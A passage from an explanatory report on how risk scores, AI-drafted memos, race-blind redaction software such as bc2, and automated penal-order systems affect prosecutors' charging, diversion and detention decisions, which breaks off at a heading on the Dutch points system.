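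In July 2026 a California appeals court considered a civil case in which a lawyer had added AI-supplied quotations to a brief and left his paralegal to verify them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) reports that the court found this plan inappropriate even if the paralegal had verified the quotations, because lawyers must read the authorities they cite. The court added that the lawyer should have been suspicious of quotations that said exactly what he needed. A prosecutor could be similarly suspicious of an AI-drafted charging memo that confidently states a suspect's intent when the police report contains almost nothing about it.

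The ruling covers documents that lawyers file in court, where an opponent can check whether a cited case exists. A charging memo normally stays inside the prosecutor's office. If the memo on the headphones case includes an admission the woman never made, her lawyer may never see it, and only the prosecutor and the supervisor who receives the memo could catch the error.

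## Risk scores and the choice between charge, diversion and detention

A charging memo deals mostly with what the suspect has done, but prosecutors also consider what she may do next when they decide whether to offer her diversion or ask a judge to detain her. For these decisions they can consult a risk-assessment instrument, a formula that scores how likely a person is to miss court or be arrested again. Courts across the United States use one such formula that requires only nine facts and simple addition.

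### Scoring one defendant

The philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures developed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to help judges set the conditions for releasing someone before trial. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2021), which supports the places that use the PSA, researchers built it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions and validated it on another 500,000. Selective labels are a problem here too, because researchers can't observe whether a person kept in jail would have missed a hearing if released.

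Suppose the woman with the headphones is in an American jail, booked for theft and assault. She has no convictions, but an earlier shoplifting charge is still pending and she missed one hearing in that case. The table shows her points, using the values in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A dash means the factor doesn't count towards that score.

| Factor | Her answer | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
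|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 19 | – | 2 | – |
| Current violent offence | Yes | – | – | 2 |
| Violent offence and aged 20 or younger | Yes | – | – | 1 |
| Pending charge | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior conviction (misdemeanour or felony) | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed hearing in the past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed hearing before that | No | 0 | – | – |
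| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | **3** | **6** | **4** |
| **Result** | | **4 out of 6** | **4 out of 6** | **Violence flag** |

(The PSA counts misdemeanour and felony convictions separately for the new-arrest score. She has neither, so the table combines them.)

The points for missing court and for a new arrest are each converted to a scale from 1 to 6, where higher numbers mean higher risk. Three or four points for missing court become a 4, as do five or six points for a new arrest. The third total produces only a yes or no, with four or more points resulting in a violence flag. The arithmetic is simple, but the developers' rules forbid staff to do it by hand in real cases, to avoid mistakes.

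Half of the points in her new-arrest score come from the pending charge, which no court has yet tested. If the prosecutor had dropped the earlier case before this arrest, she would score 3 on both scales and have no flag. The missed hearing would still count, because Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) includes missed hearings in cases that a prosecutor later dismissed or never filed.

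The score also depends on the current charge. Each jurisdiction keeps its own list of violent offences, and the example assumes that the list includes her assault charge. Staff first calculate the score from the charge at booking and must update it if a prosecutor changes the charge. A prosecutor who kept the theft charge and dropped the assault would therefore remove the violence flag, despite having learned nothing new about how dangerous she is.

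### From a score to a recommendation

Each place draws up a table that turns scores on the two scales into recommended conditions of release. Tuolumne County (2024), in California, uses a table in which her two scores of 4 lead to the second of four release levels. She would get reminders of court dates and a monthly check for new charges, along with any conditions the judge adds. The table doesn't use the violence flag, though staff may move her up a level because of the circumstances of the offence.

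Tuolumne's table also lists 68 per cent of people with a new-arrest score of 4 as likely to avoid arrest. Until the county has its own data, it is using percentages from the places where researchers developed and validated the PSA. Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* gives 78 per cent for the same score and 70 per cent for a 6, the highest score. A Missouri defendant who scores 6 may therefore be about as likely to avoid arrest as a defendant who scores 4 elsewhere, and a prosecutor who sees only the score wouldn't know this.

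Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) advises against ever including detention in such a table. The law determines who can be detained, and the table is meant to be used only after a judge has decided on release. By contrast, New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) gives a preliminary recommendation against release if a defendant scores 6 on either scale, or has both a violence flag and a violent current charge.

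The woman has a flag and a violent charge. If her offences are too minor for an indictment, the framework changes the recommendation to release with phone and in-person contact, each every other week. But New Jersey's robbery law can cover force used while fleeing from a theft. If the police or prosecutors charged the push as robbery, which is indictable, the recommendation against release would stand. Her nine answers would be the same in both cases, so the choice of charge would decide whether the court's staff recommended releasing her.

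### How the scores reach prosecutors

New Jersey also uses the PSA in the charging decision. After police fingerprint an arrested person, a court computer program produces a preliminary score, which police and prosecutors see before they choose between a summons and a warrant. Under *Attorney General Law Enforcement Directive 2016-6 v3.0* (Porrino, 2017), a judge who approves a warrant sends the person to jail for up to 48 hours, and prosecutors can request detention until trial only for someone charged by warrant.

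The New Jersey Attorney General's Office's *Directive 2016-6 v2.0* lowered from 4 to 3 the score, on either scale, at which officers should presumptively apply for a warrant. Prosecutors should presumptively ask for detention when a person accused of a first- or second-degree crime scores 4 or more for a new arrest, or when there is a violence flag. On a charge of second-degree robbery, the woman with the headphones would meet both conditions.

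A presumption of this kind comes close to the fourth degree of delegation, where software sets an outcome that stands unless someone changes it, but a lawyer still has to file the motion and a judge has to grant it. Prosecutors can also overcome the presumption, and the directive does not let them hand the decision on detention to the police. These thresholds date from 2017 and may have changed. Police were still using the preliminary score in December 2023, when the courts announced changes to it in *Directive #22-23* (New Jersey Courts, 2023).

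The same directive introduced a second score, the Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment. It has thirteen items, and an officer completes it in about ten minutes from the suspect's record and an interview with the victim. A score of 5 means a 53 per cent likelihood of another assault on a partner, and it creates a presumption that the prosecutor will seek detention. New Jersey's judiciary had declined to use the score, saying that judges could not consider it without legislation. Porrino, then the attorney general, told prosecutors to use it anyway and to pass relevant information to the judge, but he prohibited them from giving the judge the score, so the judge who hears the motion doesn't know that a score prompted it.

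Prosecutors have also tried to change what the court's framework recommends. In a letter to the courts, the New Jersey Attorney General's Office complained that the PSA gave too little weight to the danger in firearms cases, and asked for certain gun charges to trigger a recommendation against release regardless of the score. The 2024 framework includes a list of charges that have this effect.

The PSA's effect on plea offers is much less clear. A prosecutor who has the score can consider it when negotiating, but no published policy appears to set plea offers by PSA score. The indirect effect, through detention, may be larger, because a defendant jailed after a successful detention motion has a strong reason to accept any offer that gets her out.

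Risk scores have a more formal role in diversion. In Milwaukee County, Wisconsin, people who score as low risk can enter a programme before any charge is filed, according to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Connecting individuals with social services rather than pursuing traditional prosecution*. Those with moderate or high scores may get deferred prosecution, in which the prosecutor files the charge first. The Milwaukee County District Attorney's Office's *Pre-charge Diversion Program* requires a charge that prosecutors could prove beyond reasonable doubt, so they can't use a low score to dispose of a weak case. The county gives everyone booked into its jail the PSA and a separate screening test for reoffending, but the programme's rules mention only "one or more" validated scales.

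The two programmes affect a person's PSA score differently after a new arrest, because deferred prosecution counts as a pending charge and diversion before charge does not. People whose higher initial scores helped send them to deferred prosecution would therefore get three more points for the new arrest.

### Durham's tool for sorting suspects

The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) affected prosecution more directly. Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, used it to help decide which people in custody could join Checkpoint, a programme that offered an alternative to prosecution. HART put each person in one of three groups: likely to commit a serious offence within two years, likely to commit only a less serious one, or unlikely to commit any. Checkpoint was for the middle group, so a high-risk forecast could lead to a prosecution that the person would otherwise have avoided.

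Unlike the PSA, which is a short sum, HART was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a series of questions, such as whether the suspect is under 25 and whether the last arrest was within a year. The training program builds each tree from a different random sample of cases, and the forecast is the category that most trees reach. According to the University of Cambridge, HART drew on 104,000 custody histories from a five-year period, each with a two-year follow-up. Most of its variables concerned the suspect's offending history, but it also used age, gender and geographical area, so two people with identical records could in principle get different forecasts because of where they lived.

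The developers considered it worse to call a dangerous person safe than to call a safe person dangerous, so they deliberately made the second error more likely by giving the first more weight. In a simplified version with two categories, suppose the first error counts as a loss of 2 and the second as a loss of 1. For a suspect with a 40 per cent chance of committing a serious offence, a forecast of "low" has an expected loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and a forecast of "high" has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model should therefore forecast "high", although the suspect will probably not commit a serious offence. In general, if the first error has c times the weight of the second, the model should forecast "high" once the probability of a serious offence passes 1/(1 + c), which is a half with equal weights and a third in this example.

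A custody officer has good reason to prefer this kind of caution, since a suspect who is released might kill someone. It suits a diversion scheme less well, because overcautious errors harm suspects who would have done well on Checkpoint but get a criminal record instead.

ITPro's *Durham police look to AI for custody judgements* reported that in a trial that began in 2013, HART's low-risk forecasts were right 98 per cent of the time and its high-risk forecasts 88 per cent. The forecasts did not influence officers during the trial. Neither figure covers the middle group, which Checkpoint was meant for. Accuracy fell when researchers tested the model on cases they had not used to build it.

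*Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reported preliminary results from a two-year pilot in which custody sergeants and HART rated the same people. HART was slightly better overall. Geoffrey Barnes, who helped to develop HART, oversaw the study. He and Sheena Urwin, then Durham's head of criminal justice, also co-wrote *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018), an article on the legal lessons of the tool. An independent evaluation would carry more weight, although their involvement doesn't make the results wrong.

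Durham has since stopped using HART. A small gain over experienced sergeants may not justify the work of keeping such a model up to date, particularly one first trained on records from 2008 to 2012.

### Why two kinds of fairness conflict

Groups can also differ in how often they suffer each kind of error. Critics of risk scores often ask for equal error rates, so that harmless people in one racial group are no more likely to be labelled high risk than harmless people in another. Defenders often point to equal calibration, meaning that the same score corresponds to the same rate of rearrest in every group. An imperfect score generally can't meet both standards when the groups have different overall rates of rearrest, known as base rates.

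An invented example shows why. A formula sorts 100 people from each of two groups into "high" and "low". In both groups, 60 per cent of the people it labels high and 20 per cent of those it labels low are rearrested, so it is equally calibrated for both. In total, 50 people are rearrested in group A and 30 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high | 75 | 25 |
| … and rearrested | 45 | 15 |
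| … and not rearrested | 30 | 10 |
| Labelled low | 25 | 75 |
| … and rearrested | 5 | 15 |
| … and not rearrested | 20 | 60 |
| Share of harmless people labelled high | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Share of rearrested people labelled low | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

A harmless person in group A is about four times as likely to get the worse label as one in the other group, even though nobody treated the groups differently and the label means the same thing in both.

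The conflict isn't peculiar to these numbers. Let b be a group's base rate, v the share of people labelled high who are rearrested, and m the share of rearrested people whom the formula misses. The formula correctly labels b(1 − m) of the whole group high. For every such person it wrongly labels (1 − v)/v others high. Dividing by the harmless share of the group, 1 − b, gives the rate at which harmless people get the wrong label:

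b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If two groups reoffend at different rates, a risk score whose "high" ratings are correct equally often in both groups, and which misses the same share of reoffenders in both, must have a different false positive rate for each. The only exceptions are a score that wrongly flags nobody and one that correctly flags nobody. An office could equalise the error rates by setting a different cut-off for each group, but "high" would then mean a different risk depending on the group. American courts might also object to using race to set a cut-off.

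Which kind of fairness matters more depends on what happens to people labelled high risk. Where the label only leads to an extra text message before court, calibration seems more important, because the office wants to send reminders where they are needed. Where it rules out diversion, the 30 harmless people in group A have a serious complaint. The base rates are also open to dispute, because they count arrests. If the police patrol group A's neighbourhoods more heavily, some of the difference between 50 and 30 comes from the patrols, and a perfectly calibrated score will reproduce that part of the difference.

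### Whether prosecution helps

A prosecutor deciding whether to charge someone needs to know how much a charge would change that person's likelihood of being arrested again. A risk score estimates only the likelihood itself, given how the system usually treats such people, so even an accurate and fair score would not be enough to decide whether to charge.

Suppose one suspect has a 60 per cent chance of rearrest whether or not the prosecutor charges him. Another has a 30 per cent chance if charged and 15 per cent if not. A risk score would correctly rank the first suspect as more likely to be rearrested, but charging him would not lower that chance, and charging the second suspect would double hers. A prosecutor may still want to charge the first suspect because of what he did to the victim, but his risk score is not a reason to do so.

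Comparing people whom prosecutors charged with people they let go would not reveal this effect, because prosecutors let go the ones who already seemed less likely to reoffend. Agan, Doleac and Harvey (2023), in *Misdemeanor Prosecution*, avoided this problem by studying Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston. The district attorney's office there assigned nonviolent misdemeanour cases to assistant prosecutors more or less at random, and some prosecutors were consistently more lenient than others. Similar defendants therefore had different chances of prosecution depending on who handled their case.

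The calculation works roughly like this, with invented numbers. Strict prosecutors drop 200 of 1,000 cases, and lenient ones drop 300 of another 1,000. Later, 260 defendants in the first group and 245 in the second face a new complaint. Since the groups are otherwise alike, the difference of 15 must come from the 100 people whose cases only a lenient prosecutor would drop. Dropping a case therefore lowers the risk of a new complaint by 15 percentage points for those 100 people.

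In the real data, non-prosecution cut the likelihood of a new criminal complaint within two years by 53 per cent and the number of complaints by 60 per cent. The effect was largest for people with no criminal record, which suggests that avoiding a first record is an important reason for it. The Colorado Department of Public Safety (2021), summarizing an earlier draft, mentions another possible reason. People the office prosecuted spent an average of 185 days with an open case, and the appointments and hearings can disrupt work and family life.

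These effects are large, but they apply to marginal defendants, those whom a strict prosecutor would charge and a lenient one would not. We can infer little from them about people whom every prosecutor would charge. The method also depends on lenient prosecutors helping defendants only by dropping cases. If they also offered better terms to the people they did prosecute, some of the benefit would come from those terms. A complaint is a record of police action, so offences that nobody noticed are not counted.

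Suffolk County later adopted a presumption against prosecuting a list of nonviolent misdemeanours. After the change, Agan and colleagues found fewer new complaints against defendants within a year and no apparent increase in reported crime. This suggests that dropping cases does not encourage other people to offend, but the evidence is weaker than that from the assignment of cases because the policy change affected everyone at once.

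The study and the PSA could support different decisions about the woman with the headphones. With no record and only a theft charge, she would resemble the defendants who gained most from non-prosecution, but her age would add two points to her PSA score for risk of a new arrest. With the assault charge, the study would not apply to her, because it covered only nonviolent offences.

Milwaukee's results are also a reason not to treat a risk score as a guide to who will benefit. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates programmes, calls the county's diversion scheme for low-risk people effective, because participants had a lower rearrest rate after two years than a comparison group. *Program Profile* (CrimeSolutions, 2024) rates the scheme for medium-risk people as having no effects, based on one study. An office that looked only at risk might have concentrated on medium-risk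 people, among whom there is more reoffending to prevent. However, only the low-risk scheme spares people a filed charge, which may be why it worked.

### Triage scores in Norfolk

A few researchers now want to give prosecutors an estimate of a decision's effect for each defendant. The law professor James Greiner and the statistician Kosuke Imai, both at Harvard, are developing what they call triage scores. These are meant to compare the likely benefits and harms of different decisions about the same person, not to show which file to read first.

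Norfolk, Virginia, and Philadelphia Legal Assistance are the first two partners in a 24-month study of a new AI tool, according to WVTF's *Norfolk prosecutors partner with Harvard to test new AI tool*. The researchers want to know whether offering a plea deal makes a person less likely to reoffend, makes no difference or makes things worse. Norfolk's city council accepted a $38,251 grant to pay a part-time analyst in the prosecutor's office, who will compile the case data Harvard needs to build the model, then track outcomes once testing begins.

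The Norfolk researchers will face the same difficulty as the Suffolk study. Prosecutors presumably offer better deals to people they trust, for reasons that may never appear in a database, such as a supportive employer who came to court. A model trained on those records could wrongly attribute the employer's effect on crime to the generous offer. The researchers might solve this by using chance differences between prosecutors, as in Suffolk, or by randomising some offers, but WVTF's report doesn't describe the method. Estimating an effect for each person is also much harder than estimating an average for a large group, and a single city's office may not have enough cases.

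Someone must also decide how to weigh the outcomes. Suppose a generous offer spares a defendant three months in jail but raises the chance of another shop theft by two percentage points. Whether that offer is worth making is a policy question, and if the weights are built into the software, a prosecutor may not notice that someone has already answered it.

Ramin Fatehi, Norfolk's chief prosecutor, said that no outside body would oversee how his office uses the recommendations. He said that he and his office were the safeguards, and promised to assess each case individually instead of following the model mechanically. Harvard's researchers plan to publish their findings when the study ends.

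## Software that hides the suspect's race from the prosecutor

In 2022, California's legislature unanimously passed a law that requires prosecutors to make a first decision in most cases without seeing the race of the people involved. Most offices use software to hide it.

### Two decisions on one file

The law took effect for prosecutors in January 2025. Under the California Department of Justice's *Race-Blind Charging Guidelines* (2024), a computer program, or a person with no part in charging the case, first removes from the police report the names, any stated race or ethnicity, and any description of skin colour of suspects, victims and witnesses. A prosecutor who doesn't know the removed details reads the redacted report and records whether to charge the suspect, without choosing the offences. The same prosecutor then reads the full file, including all the other evidence, and makes the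 ordinary charging decision.

If the prosecutor switches between charging and declining, the office must record the change and the reason for it. It must generally disclose both on request once the case is over. Offices may offer prosecutors a list of standard reasons, such as a video that revealed a defence or a mistake in the redaction. A prosecutor who would charge the woman with the headphones on both readings need not give a reason, whether the charge is theft alone or theft with a serious assault.

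Offices may exempt whole classes of cases from blind review. The law, as reproduced by the legal website Counsel Stack, lists homicides, hate crimes, domestic violence, sex crimes and gang crimes, among others, partly because these depend more on witnesses' credibility or forensic evidence. It also lists physical confrontations caught on video. An office could therefore skip the blind review in the headphones case if the shop's camera recorded the push.

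### How bc2 redacts a report

Half of California's county prosecutors use bc2, a free, open-source program from the Computational Policy Lab, a university research group. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how it works. The program first turns the whole police file, including scanned pages, into plain text. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, then picks out the passages written in full sentences and leaves out the form fields, such as the boxes for race and date of birth.

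In a second request, GPT-4.1 redacts those passages by replacing each detail with a label, so that the prosecutor can still follow who did what. "Daniel Ortiz stopped Maya Brown, a Black woman with braids, outside Dale's Audio on Mill Street" might become "Guard 1 stopped Suspect 1, a Race 1 woman with Hairstyle 1, outside Store 1 on Street 1". The model has to distinguish the race in "a Black woman" from the color in "black headphones", and the name Will from the verb. It also translates foreign speech into English and marks it as translated, so the prosecutor can't tell which language was spoken but can tell that it wasn't English.

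Language models sometimes reword text they should leave alone, so bc2 compares the result with the original and tries again if too much has changed outside the labels. By default it allows changes to a tenth of the characters, because a stricter limit rejected good redactions over trivial edits such as "an" becoming "a". A 3,000-character narrative could therefore lose a 50-word passage without being rejected, and that is long enough to contain the woman's explanation that she forgot. The prosecutor would still see the explanation in the full file.

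The redacted narrative then goes to the office's case management system, where the prosecutor reads it and records the first decision. The processing takes a minute or two, according to *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* (Poggio, 2025).

The 2019 version, bc1, relied mainly on fixed rules. It matched the text against a list of every street and neighbourhood in one county (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, *Blind Justice*, 2021). To avoid redacting ordinary words like "main", bc1 treated a match as a street only if a number came before it or a word like "road" came after. A separate name-recognition program supplemented these rules. On 30 narratives from that county, bc1 found 97 per cent of the details it was meant to hide. Each narrative contained about 100 such details, so bc1 missed about three per narrative.

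Rules written for one county also work badly elsewhere. Walia and colleagues ran bc1 on reports from 88 jurisdictions without adapting it to any of them, and it left at least one name in 95.5 per cent of narratives, compared with 2.1 per cent for bc2. California has about 600 law enforcement agencies, too many for the researchers to write rules for each.

### Use and errors in 2025

Walia and colleagues found through public records requests that 29 of the state's 58 counties used bc2 in early 2025 and 17 used something else. Five said they were not complying, and seven didn't reply. San Francisco, where the researchers had tested bc1, was one of the five. Its district attorney had reported that the office needed about $1.4 million for software and some seven extra staff.

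In 2025, prosecutors in 17 offices completed blind reviews with bc2 in at least 119,030 cases, about half of them in Los Angeles. According to *Implementation of Race-Blind Charging* (Katz, 2025), a memo to the county's prosecutors, the Los Angeles office planned to add the process to its case systems about two months after the legal deadline. The office completed a blind review in 58,625 of the 93,091 cases it referred for one, and the published figures don't include reasons for the rest. In the other offices, the most common obstacle was that the prosecutor already knew about the case or had seen identifying information, which happened about 3,700 times.

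Walia and colleagues tested bc2 on 1,067 police reports from across the country. After redaction, 3.3 per cent of the narratives still contained a detail that the law requires offices to hide. The share rose to 6.7 per cent when the researchers also counted locations, which bc2 hides although the law doesn't require it. This measure is strict, since a single missed name in a long report counts as a failure. An earlier version failed on 30.0 per cent of the narratives by the broader measure, partly because it missed abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black male. The researchers found and fixed such problems using the same reports on which they measured the improvement, so they acknowledge that the true error rate may be higher.

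The researchers were also evaluating their own program, and another language model, GPT-5.5, did most of the checking. It sometimes flagged harmless details such as a person's height. A human reviewer checked 103 reports so that the researchers could correct for the model's mistakes, but only 25 were as long as the reports in the main test. At a failure rate of 3.3 per cent, 25 reports would contain about one failure on average, so the human check provides little independent evidence for such a low rate.

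Prosecutors' own reports suggest an even lower failure rate, 0.698 per cent. However, the published counts give that figure only if the total includes all of Los Angeles' referrals, and Los Angeles did not report how many redactions failed. Without Los Angeles, the rate is about 1.6 per cent. Contra Costa County reported 678 failures in 17,933 referrals, while San Luis Obispo County reported only two in 10,737. Police reports differ between counties, but a gap this large probably also reflects how carefully prosecutors looked for and recorded mistakes.

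### Guessing race from what remains

A prosecutor may still be able to guess a suspect's race from a perfectly redacted report. Walia and colleagues estimated how easily, using 1,445 reports, each about one arrested person. A language model, Grok 4.3, rated how strongly different kinds of clue, such as names, neighbourhoods, clothing and ways of speaking, suggested that the person was not white. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict race from these ratings. They repeated this for each redaction rule, leaving out the clues that the rule would hide.

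They measured the predictions with the AUC ("area under the curve"). For two reports from the same county, one about a white person and one about a non-white person, the AUC is the probability that the model gives the second person the higher chance of being non-white. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

| Information available to the model | AUC within a county |
|---|---|
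| Everything in the unredacted report | 0.821 |
| What remains after the redactions required by law | 0.702 |
| What remains after bc2's broader redactions | 0.627 |
| Little more than the alleged offence and the county's population | 0.529 |

The AUC in the last row is a practical minimum, since a prosecutor has to know what the suspect is accused of and which county the case comes from. The state's rule leaves the AUC 0.173 above that minimum. bc2 also hides locations, hairstyles, and hair and eye colour, which lowers the AUC by a further 0.075, or about 43 per cent of that gap.

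The researchers calculated these figures as if the redaction worked perfectly, because they deleted whole categories of clue instead of testing reports that bc2 had redacted. The confidence intervals for the state's rule and for bc2 also overlap slightly. The reports came from many states, and 91 per cent were about white or Black people, so the results may be a poor guide to how well the software hides the ethnicity of Hispanic suspects in California.

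An experienced prosecutor might guess a suspect's race better or worse than the model. In the 2019 pilot, a member of the research team read pairs of redacted reports and correctly picked the one with a Black suspect about 70 per cent of the time. A model given only the alleged offence had an AUC of 0.63. Walia and colleagues suggest that prosecutors in a county where most suspects belong to a disadvantaged group may assume that every suspect in a redacted report does too, and treat them all equally harshly.

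### Whether charging has changed

Hiding race can only remove a bias that exists, and the evidence on that is mixed. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe a study of 36,659 people in the federal system, in which Starr and Rehavi traced much of the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences to the prosecutor's initial charges, especially those with mandatory minimum sentences. Robertson, Baughman and Wright, in *Race and Class* (2019), gave prosecutors invented cases and randomly varied the suspect's race and class, and found no evidence of racial bias. Other researchers found little sign of it among San Francisco's prosecutors, and a few studies even found bias in favour of minority suspects. (The memo experiment by Pulvino and colleagues found no clear race effect either, but it tested a language model.)

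Some of the disagreement comes from the methods used. Researchers who compare real cases can't see everything the prosecutor saw, so a difference they attribute to race may come from the seriousness of the offence. Studies that use invented cases avoid this problem, but prosecutors may be more careful when they know that someone is studying them.

In the 2019 pilot, hiding race made no clear difference to final charging decisions. After adjusting for differences between cases, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated that the odds of a charge were 0.9 times as high with a blind review as without one. With only about 400 blind reviews, the plausible range ran from 0.6 to 1.4, so blind review could have substantially lowered or raised the odds. The researchers had also found little evidence of bias in the office's earlier decisions, so there may have been no bias to correct.

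In the pilot, prosecutors reversed their first decision in 144 of 416 cases, about a third, after reading the full file. They dropped 95 cases that they had at first expected to charge and charged 49 that they had expected to drop. Overall, they favoured charges in 68 per cent of cases after reading the redacted report and in 57 per cent after reading the full file.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may be harsher towards a suspect whose name they cannot see, or may overestimate how much incriminating evidence the full file will contain. Or they may prefer to charge at first because it saves them from explaining a later switch from dismissal to charge. Whatever the reason, the first decision could act as an anchor, because a prosecutor who has recorded "charge" for the woman with the headphones must then give a reason for letting her go.

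A much larger trial should provide better evidence. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko, 2023), the trial's public registration, describes a plan to randomly assign about 49,000 cases at five sites to blind or ordinary review. The researchers mainly want to find out whether blind review narrows the difference in charging rates between Black or Hispanic people and everyone else. They calculated an 81 per cent chance of detecting an effect if the difference was 2.75 percentage points and blind review removed nine-tenths of it. If the real difference is smaller, the trial could easily miss a benefit.

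In September 2026, Walia and colleagues wrote that they had recently finished a randomised trial of race-blind charging, but no results appear to have been published. Chohlas-Wood told Poggio that he would be "totally fine" with a finding that blinding makes no difference. Prosecutors using his group's software reported informally that blind review added about 20 per cent to the time they spent on a case.

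### Choosing what to hide

Memo generators and risk scores steer the prosecutor towards an outcome, but bc2 makes no recommendation. It does select what the prosecutor sees, which puts it at the second degree of delegation. Unlike someone relying on an AI summary, though, the prosecutor knows what kinds of detail are missing and is shown those details before making the final decision.

People decide which details the software hides. California's legislature and justice department chose race, names and skin colour, and let offices hide more. The research group that developed bc2 added locations, so prosecutors in the offices that adopted it don't see neighbourhood names at first. The group also decided to keep quotations in African American Vernacular English, although they can reveal race, because changing a victim's words could change the evidence.

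*Which Effect of Race?* (2026), a paper on how to measure discrimination, uses a prosecutor's file to show that researchers can choose where to draw the boundaries of "race". Besides the suspect's race or name, the file records the place of arrest and any criminal record. A researcher can hold those two details constant or let them vary with race, and each choice measures a different effect. Prosecutors face a similar choice. A long record may partly reflect heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods, yet California lets offices show prosecutors a redacted version of the record during the blind review.

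Some public defenders object to hiding race, telling Poggio that prosecutors should consider it as a mitigating factor and that biased policing has already influenced which cases reach the prosecutor. The prosecutor's office in Hennepin County, Minnesota, told its lawyers to consider a defendant's race and age in plea negotiations. The US Justice Department investigated the policy and closed the case after the office revised it, according to FOX 9's *Feds drop investigation into 'race-based' Hennepin County Attorney's Office policy*. The office maintains that it never treated defendants differently because of race.

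California's blind review also doesn't cover the choice of charges, which is where Starr and Rehavi found the disparity. Prosecutors make that choice at the second review, when they can see the suspect's race. Such a choice is in dispute in Yolo County, the first county to build race redaction into its case management system. In July 2026 Judge Catherine Rayhill found that the district attorney's office had sought special circumstances, which expose a murder defendant to life without parole or death, more often against Black defendants than against comparable defendants of other races. She struck the special-circumstance allegations against two Black men but left the murder charges in place.

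According to Davis Vanguard's *Judge Finds Pattern of Racial Disparity in Yolo DA Charging Decisions* (2026), the office sought special circumstances against six of 13 Black defendants, 14 of 30 Hispanic defendants and five of 19 white defendants between 2012 and 2024. If it had sought them against one fewer Black defendant, the rate for Black defendants would have been about the same as for all other defendants combined. But California's Racial Justice Act doesn't require proof of intent, and Rayhill relied on more than these totals, including the office's failure to give race-neutral reasons for the disparity.

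The office then dismissed the case on the day set for trial and immediately refiled it. Defence lawyers said the new complaint contained the same special circumstances, according to Davis Vanguard's *After Historic Racial Justice Act Ruling, Yolo DA Dismisses, Refiles Murder Case* (2026). The office also tried to remove Rayhill from the new case. She refused to step aside, and the court had not yet decided whether the refiled allegations could proceed.

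## Minor offences charged in bulk with little or no individual review

In some European systems for minor offences, a prosecutor might not read the file unless the accused objects, whereas California requires prosecutors to read many files twice. Many of these European systems rely on the penal order, a written conviction and penalty that a prosecutor proposes or issues without a trial and that becomes final unless the accused objects. These systems are closer to automated charging than the language models in prosecutors' offices are, although they use much simpler rules, usually a fixed amount for each offence and a deadline after which the penalty is final.

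### From a speed camera to a penalty

Suppose a camera photographs a car travelling at 62 kilometres an hour in a 50 zone. The details differ between countries, but a highly automated system works roughly like this.

| Step | What happens | Who could stop the case |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The camera records the speed, time and number plate | A technician who has found the camera faulty |
| Identification | Software reads the plate and looks up the vehicle's registered keeper | An officer who checks the photograph and notices a misread plate |
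| Penalty | Software looks up the fixed amount for that speed | Nobody, because the table leaves no choice |
| Notice | A computer prints the demand and a contractor posts it | The keeper, by objecting or naming another driver |
| Objection | An official opens the file, often for the first time | A prosecutor, who can drop the case |
| Hearing | A judge considers the evidence | The judge, by acquitting the driver |

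If the keeper pays or ignores the notice, the last two steps never happen, and the only person who has looked at the case may be the officer who checked the photograph. Nobody has asked whether prosecuting this case is in the public interest. Someone considered that question only in a general sense, when setting the tolerance and the tariff. A father driving a sick child to hospital gets the same notice as everyone else and has to write in to explain.

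A photograph of a number plate also doesn't prove who was driving. France requires companies to name the drivers of their vehicles, and since 2017 a company whose legal representative doesn't do so has received a separate demand for 675 euros. The Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman, received a very large number of complaints about this, according to its report *Les infractions liées à la non-désignation de conducteur* (2023).

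Objecting can cost more than the fine. In February 2025 prosecutors in Basel fined a man 40 francs for a traffic offence and added 205.80 francs in costs, according to a decision of Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, the Bundesgericht. He objected but missed the hearing in April, so the judge treated his objection as withdrawn. Another Swiss driver received a penal order for speeding in January 2021 and was still contesting it the next year before the cantonal appeal court, the Obergericht Nidwalden (2022). Few people would contest a small fine for that long, so a low rate of objections is weak evidence that the notices are correct.

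### French fixed fines for crimes

France has extended fixed fines from traffic violations to some *délits*, a more serious class of offence that includes drug use. An officer on the street files an electronic report, and a national centre in Rennes processes the fine under the authority of the city's prosecutor. Simone Gaboriau, a former president of a magistrates' union, objects that the police can now punish a crime without involving a magistrate. She argues in *L'amende forfaitaire délictuelle* (2023) that this weakens people's rights, especially those of the most vulnerable.

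The comparison with speed cameras is weaker than it looks. A camera measures the speed, but an officer who fines someone for drug use has to decide what the substance is and who was carrying it. The centre then works from the officer's report, so any mistake by the officer will usually come to light only if the person contests the fine.

People contesting France's fixed criminal fine (*amende forfaitaire délictuelle*) have had to pay a deposit. In 2023 the Défenseure des droits proposed abolishing this requirement, according to Vie publique's *Amende forfaitaire délictuelle* (2023). She also wanted clearer information for the people fined and more staff to check that the fines were lawful. In October 2022 French deputies had rejected a simpler safeguard. *Amendement n° CL513*, proposed by Regol, Iordanoff and colleagues (2022), would have required the officer always to tell people how to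 appeal.

### The Dutch points system

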